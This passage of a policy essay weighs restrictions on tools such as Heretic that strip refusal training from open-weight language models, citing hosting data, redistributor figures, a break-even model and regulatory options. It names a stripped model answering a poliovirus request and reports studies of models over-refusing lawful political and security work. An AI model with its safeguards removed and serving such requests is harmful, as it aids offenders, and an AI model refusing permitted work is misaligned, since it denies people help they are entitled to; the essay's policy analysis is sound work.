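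Academic conferences already have a mild version of this. NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, where Arditi's paper appeared, asks authors what safeguards they have put in place for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. Authors can say they have none without being automatically rejected. A stricter conference could refuse papers that come with a stripping tool, but this would affect only people who want to publish there. Weidmann released Heretic on GitHub, whose rules allow dual-use security research. He regards safety training as censorship, so he is unlikely to follow a norm meant to protect it.

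Research on uncensored models can make them easier to find. Lin and colleagues call for hosts to act against these models, but also plan to publish their list of more than 11,000 of them once a journal or conference accepts the paper. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* names the busiest accounts. Other researchers need such details to check the work, and Hugging Face could use them to decide what to remove. Giving the full list to hosts and to researchers who ask for it, and publishing only the totals, would keep most of the benefit.

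Uploaders can also set conditions. The stripped GLM-5.3 that stayed on Hugging Face after October requires users to agree to terms before downloading it. This kind of gate gives the uploader users' account names and email addresses, which might discourage people who fear leaving a trace. But the uploader decides whom to admit and has no obligation to check what they want the model for.

### Where the Civitai models went

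Civitai, a site for sharing image models, is one host that has restricted what its users can share. Many users had made models that reproduced the faces of real people, and others used these models to create pornography of those people without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from its payment processors, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people. It gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models.

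Users spent that time organising on the chat service Discord to save the models, which they downloaded and put on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still there more than a week after 404 Media's article appeared.

The payment companies changed Civitai's policy within weeks, which years of criticism hadn't done, and the models moved to a larger site. The ban still had some use, because Civitai had an audience looking for image models and tools for using them, and somebody browsing there could no longer stumble on a model of a classmate. Nobody has reported how many of the banned models never reappeared, or whether people made fewer images afterward. A ban by one host will work better if the next host has the same rule,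 and Civitai's warning gave people time to make copies.

Payment companies would have less influence over stripped language models, because most people who make them give them away. They could put pressure on a business that sells access to one, or on Hugging Face, which has paying customers, though nearly all of those customers use it for something else. Card companies would be poor judges of whether a security firm has a good reason to use a stripped model, because they tend to avoid whole categories of business that look risky.

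Copies of a model can stay online even when every host agrees that it should be removed. In November 2026, a researcher scanned all of Hugging Face's public models and found five that contained a hidden program for taking over Windows computers. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported that people had downloaded them 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still available from Ollama's catalogue. At least two of the five were presented as uncensored, so anyone who downloads models stripped of safety training from strangers risks installing malware.

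Some users are already preparing for a wider ban. The archive that the Korean forum describes shares its files by BitTorrent, in which members send pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central store for a host to delete. At the end of November it listed 33 models, 23 of them stripped. All the originals were still on Hugging Face, so members were saving copies in case they disappeared. New members need an invitation or have to apply, and anyone who shares the only copy of a model earns four times the usual credit. The collection is very small next to the thousands on Hugging Face. If models survived only in places like this, most casual users would be unable to get them, but a patient criminal still could.

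### The redistributors

Redistributors publish the compressed copies that most people need to run a stripped model. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies per original, but popular makers' models get far more. One maker's 192 models led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. The remaining originals had fewer than two each on average, and some probably had none. If Hugging Face deleted an original with no copies, the model might disappear from public view, but copies of a popular model would remain unless the company looked for them too.

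Lin and colleagues found that 33 percent of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also been copied to at least one of five other large platforms. Their count includes ordinary models that never had proper safeguards, so the share for models stripped of safety training could be lower. Even at 33 percent, two-thirds were on none of those platforms, so Hugging Face acting alone would make many models harder to get, at least until somebody uploaded them elsewhere.

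10a Labs argues that supply is most concentrated among redistributors. Twenty-two makers account for 31 percent of the originals, while three redistributors published 52 percent of the copies. A host that wanted to reduce access quickly would achieve more by acting against those three accounts than against hundreds of makers, most of whom uploaded a single model.

One of the three accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its models, after 10a Labs had collected its data. This should have been a good test of whether removal works, but *Uncensored Open-weight Models* states that the account's 936 copies "continue to persist" elsewhere without giving the number that remain or explaining how the company checked. It also leaves open whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. The claim is plausible, since anyone could have saved the files or compressed the same originals again.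 It would be easy to test by searching for each of the 936 models, and Hugging Face could check whether their total downloads fell.

Closing redistributors' accounts would also remove ordinary models that they convert, which people run at home for privacy or because they can't afford a larger computer. According to 10a Labs, stripped models made up 80 percent of the largest account's output, 74 percent of the second's and 6 percent of the third's. On those figures, closing the first two would remove 3,841 stripped copies, 47 percent of the total, along with about 1,050 other models. Closing the third would remove only 364 more stripped copies and at least 5,700 ordinary ones.

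Closing the third account could remove many more ordinary models than that. 10a Labs also reports that the account has more than 26,000 models, and 364 is only 1.4 percent of 26,000. If that count is right, more than 25,000 ordinary models would be lost. The other two percentages may also be unreliable, so Hugging Face would need to check its own records before closing any of the accounts.

Hugging Face would do better to remove particular models than to close accounts. The largest redistributor runs a partly automated service that takes requests from the public, and Hugging Face could require that service to skip any model its maker describes as stripped. People could still get smaller versions of ordinary Llama models. But the rule would affect researchers who study refusals on cheap computers and security teams that need a stripped model quickly, unless Hugging Face gave them another way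 to get one.

Some of the requests would go to other people. 10a Labs found at least 1,011 redistributors, and the software for compressing models is free. Without the three largest redistributors, there would still have been more than one compressed copy for every original. But new redistributors would need time to build the same service, and users would have to find them. Makers could also publish compressed versions themselves, as about a quarter already do.

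## The arguments for and against restriction, premise by premise

Two people can have unrelated reasons for opposing a ban on tools that remove safety training. One may doubt that the resulting models do much harm, while the other thinks they do but that no law would stop anyone from getting them. Numbering the premises makes it easier to see which disagreements matter and which kinds of restriction can still be justified despite them.

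### What the case for a restriction needs

The case for restricting the tools rests on five premises:

1. Stripped models enable serious harm.
2. Stripping tools add to that harm, beyond what offenders could do with the available substitutes.
3. A restriction would reduce access for people who are likely to offend.
4. The harm it prevented would outweigh its cost to research and defence.
5. No other measure would do better.

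Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism supplies much of the evidence for restriction. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, adds arguments about enforcement. Anthropic has also published concerns about open-weight models. None of them proposes a ban on tools that remove safety training, so we pieced the full argument together from their points.

All five premises have to hold, and a frightening demonstration supports only the first. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each premise should be only about 33 percent sure of the conclusion if the premises are independent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). That figure is probably too low because the premises aren't really independent: proof of great harm would also make the burden on research look small by comparison.

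### Harm, and what the tools add to it

Both sides agree that stripped models answer dangerous requests. MacCarthy describes a test by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who told a stripped Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked how to make poliovirus and got an answer. Michigan Public reported that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. Neither account establishes that the answers were correct or describes an attack that followed. Sceptics can fairly point out that stripping has been easy for about a year and that supporters of restriction still rely mostly on demonstrations.

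Supporters can reply that waiting for a proven attack is bad policy if the first one could kill thousands of people. Dario Amodei makes the best version of this point in the statement on open-weight models that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026. He worries that capable enough models could help people quickly turn viruses into weapons with widely available materials, while defending against those weapons would take years at best.

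Amodei worries about what future models may be able to do. Buytaert wrote in the same month that he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model making mass-casualty harm much easier, though he thought it was only a matter of time. The first premise is therefore plausible for future models but unproven for the models whose safety training people are removing now.

Whether the tools add anything is harder to settle. The most direct evidence is a cybercrime forum conversation that Michigan Public attributes to research by the security company Alice. One user wanted to get round a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended Heretic. At least one would-be offender had apparently run into refusals and didn't know how to avoid them.

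One objection is that the second user could have recommended an ordinary model that hardly refuses, or one of the thousands of stripped models that already existed. But substitutes work better for some crimes than for others. Ordinary models already help with much hacking but refuse most requests about explosives. A person who has to ask on a forum may also not know about the substitutes.

Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher in Nebraska, worries more about the encouragement stripped models give users than about the information. He told NPR that some of them keep a "bubbly persona" and praise the user's idea of building a bomb, which could push an isolated person further. A search engine can't encourage someone this way, but ordinary chatbots sometimes can, and some parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves. Nobody has measured whether stripping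 makes this problem worse.

The second premise is probably true of some offenders, particularly unskilled ones who want help with tasks that ordinary models usually refuse. It's much less convincing for capable hackers.

### Whether a restriction would reach likely offenders

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disputes the objection that a ban would leave dangerous models only in the hands of bad actors. He compares it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and says many countries have banned guns and become safer. In his view, people who want a dangerous model have to get it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a cloud company's computers, and American law can reach both. He thinks a ban would drive the models underground, where most people wouldn't bother to look for them.

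MacCarthy's argument is about large models that have failed a safety review, and it works best for those. Few people can run the largest models at home, so many would need a cloud company. But Heretic is a small program, and many of the models people use it on run on an ordinary computer. The comparison with guns also favors his argument, because a gun, unlike a program, can't be copied for free. His other examples include copyright infringement, which is a weak one because the ban on DVD-copying tools seems to have achieved little.

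The London law firm Mishcon de Reya takes the opposing view in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It accepts that restricting weights hinders "the lower tiers of attacker", but expects it to do very little against anyone who can train or steal a model. It also argues that safeguards controlled by AI companies mainly constrain people who follow the rules. Amodei uses similar reasoning to oppose a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models, since he thinks people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

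These positions are closer than they look. If a restriction mainly affects the lower tiers, it affects the people for whom stripping tools probably make the most difference, since someone who can train a model doesn't need Heretic. Supporters still face the problem that low-skilled offenders usually do less damage each, so a restriction could reach the right people and still prevent only a small part of the total harm. That would change if models became good enough to help an unskilled person do something catastrophic, which is what Amodei fears in biology.

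### The cost, and the alternatives

Supporters of restriction can argue that few people have a lawful need for a model without safety training, and that a good exemption would protect most of them. Mishcon de Reya's experience suggests that the need is more common than that in computer security. Its lawyers write that commercial models regularly refuse to help testers attack a client's systems or analyse criminals' tools, even when the tester has written permission. They say that running open-weight models locally is currently the only reliable way to do this work.

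But they are arguing for open-weight models in general, and an official release is often enough. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in, it used a model with its safety training intact. The firm says its experience is "not an argument for a loophole", and would prefer tiered access, in which professionals get more capable tools and accept real accountability for using them. If companies offered that widely, a ban on stripping tools would hinder defenders less. It would still hinder researchers who study refusals, because they need the weights. Nobody has reliably estimated how much research a ban would prevent or how much harm it would avert, so the fourth premise is close to a guess.

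The claim that no other measure would do better looks the weakest, at least for biological weapons. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and better security for power grids and other critical infrastructure. Screening can catch a dangerous customer whether they learned from a stripped model, an ordinary model or a textbook. Since stripped models are only one source of that knowledge, it makes sense to put safeguards on the companies that supply the materials.

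Fraud and knife attacks have no comparable bottleneck. A supporter could also point out that a legislature can both require DNA screening and ban the tools. That is fair, but once screening is in place, the remaining harm has to be enough to justify the ban's drawbacks.

Özcan and colleagues also want more investment in models that resist tampering, and Hadley considers this one of the most valuable unsolved problems in AI safety. He would like refusals to be built so deeply into a model that removing them would destroy the abilities that made it worth stealing or stripping. No developer has convincingly shown how to do this, so it is not yet an alternative to regulation.

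### The case against

The case against a restriction has three main premises:

1. Nobody can contain stripping.
2. Unrestricted models are general information tools.
3. Control over refusals concentrates power.

Opponents don't need all three. If nobody can contain the removal of safety training, a ban is useless even if it's fair. A ban that works may still be wrong if it would give governments or AI companies too much power.

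Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, held all three views in some form. The Free Press Journal reported that he died in late November 2026.

**Containment.** In May, Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool, Heretic, available even if sites such as Hugging Face took stripped models down. The law firm Akerman's *Intelligence Alert* reported that, by his count, people had downloaded models made with Heretic 13 million times by then. Download counts exaggerate the number of users, but even a small fraction of 13 million is far too many copies for any authority to collect. Anyone who has Heretic's code can also keep sharing it without Weidmann.

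Supporters of a restriction can answer that existing copies will become outdated. A model stripped in 2026 will still work in 2030, but it won't have the abilities of a 2030 model, and those are the abilities Amodei worries about. To keep up, somebody has to strip each new release and find a way to distribute it. But one competent person per release is enough, and that person can live in a country without a ban.

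Opponents of restriction have the better argument if the goal is to keep models stripped of safety training from determined people, but their case is weaker if the goal is to stop a curious or angry person from finding one in five minutes. Laws against child abuse imagery haven't eliminated it either, and hardly anyone thinks they are pointless for that reason.

**General information tools.** Weidmann's comparison of AI to a search engine is partly persuasive, because models refuse some lawful requests. In February 2024, The Future of Free Speech (2025) assessed six leading AI systems and found that their broad, vague rules often unduly restricted speech and access to information. When the organisation updated its work in April 2025, some models had become more open. This suggests that companies can fix excessive refusals themselves, although users had to wait.

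Weidmann's comparison with a search engine leaves out much of what a model can do. A search engine finds existing pages, while a model can adapt its answer to a particular person's equipment and mistakes. The best open-weight models can also carry out a break-in themselves, so the comparison fits them less well than it fits a chatbot from 2023. GLM-5.3, for example, moved between machines in a simulated network and extracted data.

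His defenders could reply that a human tutor also adapts to the student, and that the law doesn't ban tutoring just because some students are criminals, but punishes tutors who knowingly help with a crime. This is a reasonable answer when the software only gives advice, though it supports an offence based on intent more than it supports having no rule. It's less persuasive when the software does the work itself, because it is then more like a hired burglar than a tutor.

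**Power.** Weidmann objected that a few companies decide what AI may discuss, and also argued that if only powerful people had unrestricted models, this would lock in the existing power structure forever. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union raised a related concern in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). He cites George Orwell's view that complex, expensive weapons such as tanks favour despots, while muskets and rifles are "inherently democratic". When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, it looked to Stanley like a tank. A model stripped of its safety training and run on a laptop looks more like a musket. Weidmann valued such models, and Hadley fears them, for roughly that reason.

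The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) provides the best evidence that refusals can affect politics. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14 percent of requests about countries that don't. The testers used an Australian internet address, and most of the computers running the models were in the United States, so neither the testers nor the machines were subject to the restrictive countries' laws. Gemini 3 Pro still refused to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thai law. Some models refused to criticise Xi Jinping, saying they didn't criticise named leaders, but then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump.

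The board used a small number of prompts and says it can't tell whether the cause was deliberate policy, the training data or something else. It also found that when models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in countries that restrict speech. Removing a model's safety training stops refusals but wouldn't necessarily change that advice. Heretic also needs a model's weights, so it can't remove refusals from closed products such as ChatGPT.

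Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann argue that a few AI companies and governments control what models may say (MCML, *Digdeep Podcast*, 2026). *Position* (2026), their paper on how censors could use safety methods, considers the objection that they exaggerate. On this view, governments have other ways to censor AI, such as banning foreign models, as China does, and courts in liberal democracies would probably stop a government from ordering AI companies to censor. But the paper notes that in the United States the First Amendment might partly protect a private company that manipulated its own model. American law might therefore restrict government control of a model's answers more than control by the company that trained it.

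That is a good reason not to give every company's refusals the force of law, but it is a weak objection to a rule that covers only refusals about nerve agents and similar weapons, because nobody's political freedom depends on getting a model's help with those. Weidmann's "forever" is also hard to defend, because governments and large companies would keep their advantages in computing power, staff and private models even if everyone else had Heretic.

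### A break-even example

Whether a ban is worthwhile depends heavily on how many offenders lack a substitute. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose that in one country, 200 people a year use a stripped model to commit a serious offence. Each offence does $2 million of harm on average. A ban on stripping tools would stop a quarter of these people from getting a stripped model, while the rest would find an old copy or a foreign supplier. The ban would cost $10 million a year in enforcement, lost research and weaker defence.

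A ban prevents an offence only if the offender can't get a stripped model and has no adequate substitute, such as an ordinary model that would answer the same questions. If *s* is the share of offenders without a substitute, the harm prevented each year is

200 × *s* × 0.25 × $2 million = $100 million × *s*

The ban breaks even when this equals $10 million, so *s* has to be at least 10 percent.

| Share of offenders without a substitute | Harm prevented | Net result of the ban |
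|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | Loss of $8 million |
| 10% | $10 million | Breaks even |
| 30% | $30 million | Gain of $20 million |

A supporter who believes the share is 30 percent and an opponent who believes it's 2 percent could reach opposite conclusions even if they agreed on every other number. That includes the number that would make the news, which is that all 200 offenders used a stripped model.

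The threshold also depends on the other numbers. If so many copies remained available that the ban reached only 5 percent of offenders, *s* would have to be at least 50 percent. If a well-designed exemption for researchers cut the cost to $4 million and the ban still reached a quarter of offenders, *s* would have to be only 4 percent.

Catastrophes matter even more. If each offence also had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $50 billion of harm, its expected harm would rise by $5 million, and the threshold would fall from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

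This last calculation is easy to misuse because it assumes that offenders without substitutes are as dangerous as other offenders. They are probably less skilled, and the people most capable of causing a catastrophe are also the most likely to find a substitute. The calculation should therefore use the average harm that the people stopped by the ban would otherwise cause. If they would cause only $500,000 of harm each, with no chance of a catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 40 percent.

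Nobody knows the real value of *s*. It surely differs between crimes, and it would rise if developers of capable open-weight models trained them to refuse more firmly.

### Six options and what each one assumes

A legislature has more choices than banning Heretic or leaving everything alone, and some of them need far fewer assumptions.

| Option | What has to be true for it to be worthwhile |
|---|---|
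| Ban on tools | All five premises of the case for restriction |
| Ban on distributing stripped models | Many offenders download stripped models and wouldn't make their own |
| Intent-based offence | Some people knowingly help offenders in ways existing law misses |
| Duties on hosts and hosted services | Companies can recognise stripped models or dangerous customers, and moving elsewhere takes some effort |
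| Removal-resistance tests before release | Some models would be too dangerous once stripped, and somebody would hold them back |
| No restriction | Each of the other options would cost more than the harm it prevented |

A **ban on tools** is the hardest option to justify. It relies on every premise, including the doubtful one that no other measure would work better. A few people who ignored the ban could supply everyone else. It would also directly hinder researchers unless the law let them both use and share the tools.

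A **ban on distributing stripped models** would mostly affect people who want a finished model, who are more likely to be unskilled and to lack substitutes. It doesn't depend on stopping everyone who can run Heretic. Researchers could still strip models privately and publish their measurements, but they would find it harder to check one another's work. The ban would need to define safety training narrowly to spare models such as R1 1776. If the evidence of harm became much stronger, it would be better to start with this ban than with a ban on tools.

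An **intent-based offence** would burden legitimate work the least, because it would apply to novelists, security testers and Weidmann's successors only if they meant to help with a crime. It fits the view that AI is a general tool. But it would probably prevent little, because fraud, murder and deliberately helping someone commit them are already illegal. It might still be useful against somebody who advertised a model stripped of its safety training to extremists without knowing of any particular plot.

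The case for **duties on hosts and hosted services** depends on who still has some control over how a model is used. It is strongest for a company that runs a stripped model for paying customers, since the company can check who they are, watch for abuse and close accounts. Such a service can appear quickly. Gizmodo reported that a startup launched its stripped version of GLM-5.3 on 31 August, the same month Z.ai released the original. Mishcon de Reya is sceptical of restricting weights, but its proposal for tiered access with accountability would fit the customer checks that Hadley recommends.

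A host that only stores files has less control, because it can't see what people do after downloading them. It could reasonably have a duty to respond to reports and remove models that their makers advertise for crime. A duty to test every upload for missing refusals would be expensive and push out smaller hosts. Some users would switch to foreign hosts under either rule, but an offender who has to find and trust an unknown foreign service loses some convenience and privacy.

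**Removal-resistance tests** have an unusual advantage in that they are compatible with the opponents' main argument, that nobody can contain stripping. If that is true, the decision to publish the weights matters more, because it is the last point at which anyone can enforce a restriction. Hadley wants developers to try stripping their own models. If the removal works and the model is highly capable, Hadley thinks the proportionate response may be a controlled release or no release.

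MacCarthy argues that the possibility of removing safety features is no reason to leave them out, and notes that people can remove them from closed models too. He is responding to the complaint that testing is pointless because people can strip a model's safeguards afterward. His argument supports building safeguards, but testing the intact model would still reveal little about the stripped one. With enough effort, researchers can remove the safeguards from practically any open-weight model, so nearly every model would fail a pass-or-fail test of resistance to removal. It would be more useful to measure what a model can do after its safeguards are removed, as OpenAI did before releasing GPT-OSS.

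Anthropic supports mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. In its July statement, the company denied ever wanting a ban on open weights, but it didn't discuss stripping tools or say what should happen to a model that fails testing. Amodei was clearer in June, when he wrote that governments should be able to block models that fail safety audits, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. The draft Senate bill that Stan described would create such a power.

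Critics argue that restriction would effectively ban open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. He also reports that OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's open letter a few days after it came out, which left Anthropic as the only major laboratory that hadn't signed. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Critics including David Sacks call this potential regulatory capture, meaning that rules made in the name of safety could protect the largest companies from competition.

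Anthropic's exemption for less capable models is a good answer to that charge. Mishcon de Reya calls it "the right structure" but insists that AI companies shouldn't set the thresholds alone. Masnick's complaint would be much stronger if regulators failed models merely because people could strip out their safety training. Hardly any capable open-weight model could then pass, and everyone would lose access to the weights, including people who never wanted to remove a refusal. That would be much worse than losing Heretic. Buytaert's demand for clear evidence before a government blocks a release is a sensible limit.

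Testing would also have to cover more than one country. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of GPT-OSS, without publishing comparable tests. Amodei accepts that testing would need to be global and thinks China might agree, because biological weapons threaten it too. MacCarthy would make testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Chinese companies a reason to cooperate. But a company that gives its weights away may not care much about access to one market.

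**No restriction** also needs an argument, namely that every other option would do more harm than good. Showing that people can copy Heretic doesn't establish that a paid service should be free to ignore obvious criminals among its customers. Mishcon de Reya offers a better defence by comparing the problem to cryptography, where engineers design systems to be secure even if an attacker knows how they work. This is good advice for computer security whatever the law says, because capable open-weight models that rarely refuse are already public. It is less reassuring in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software.
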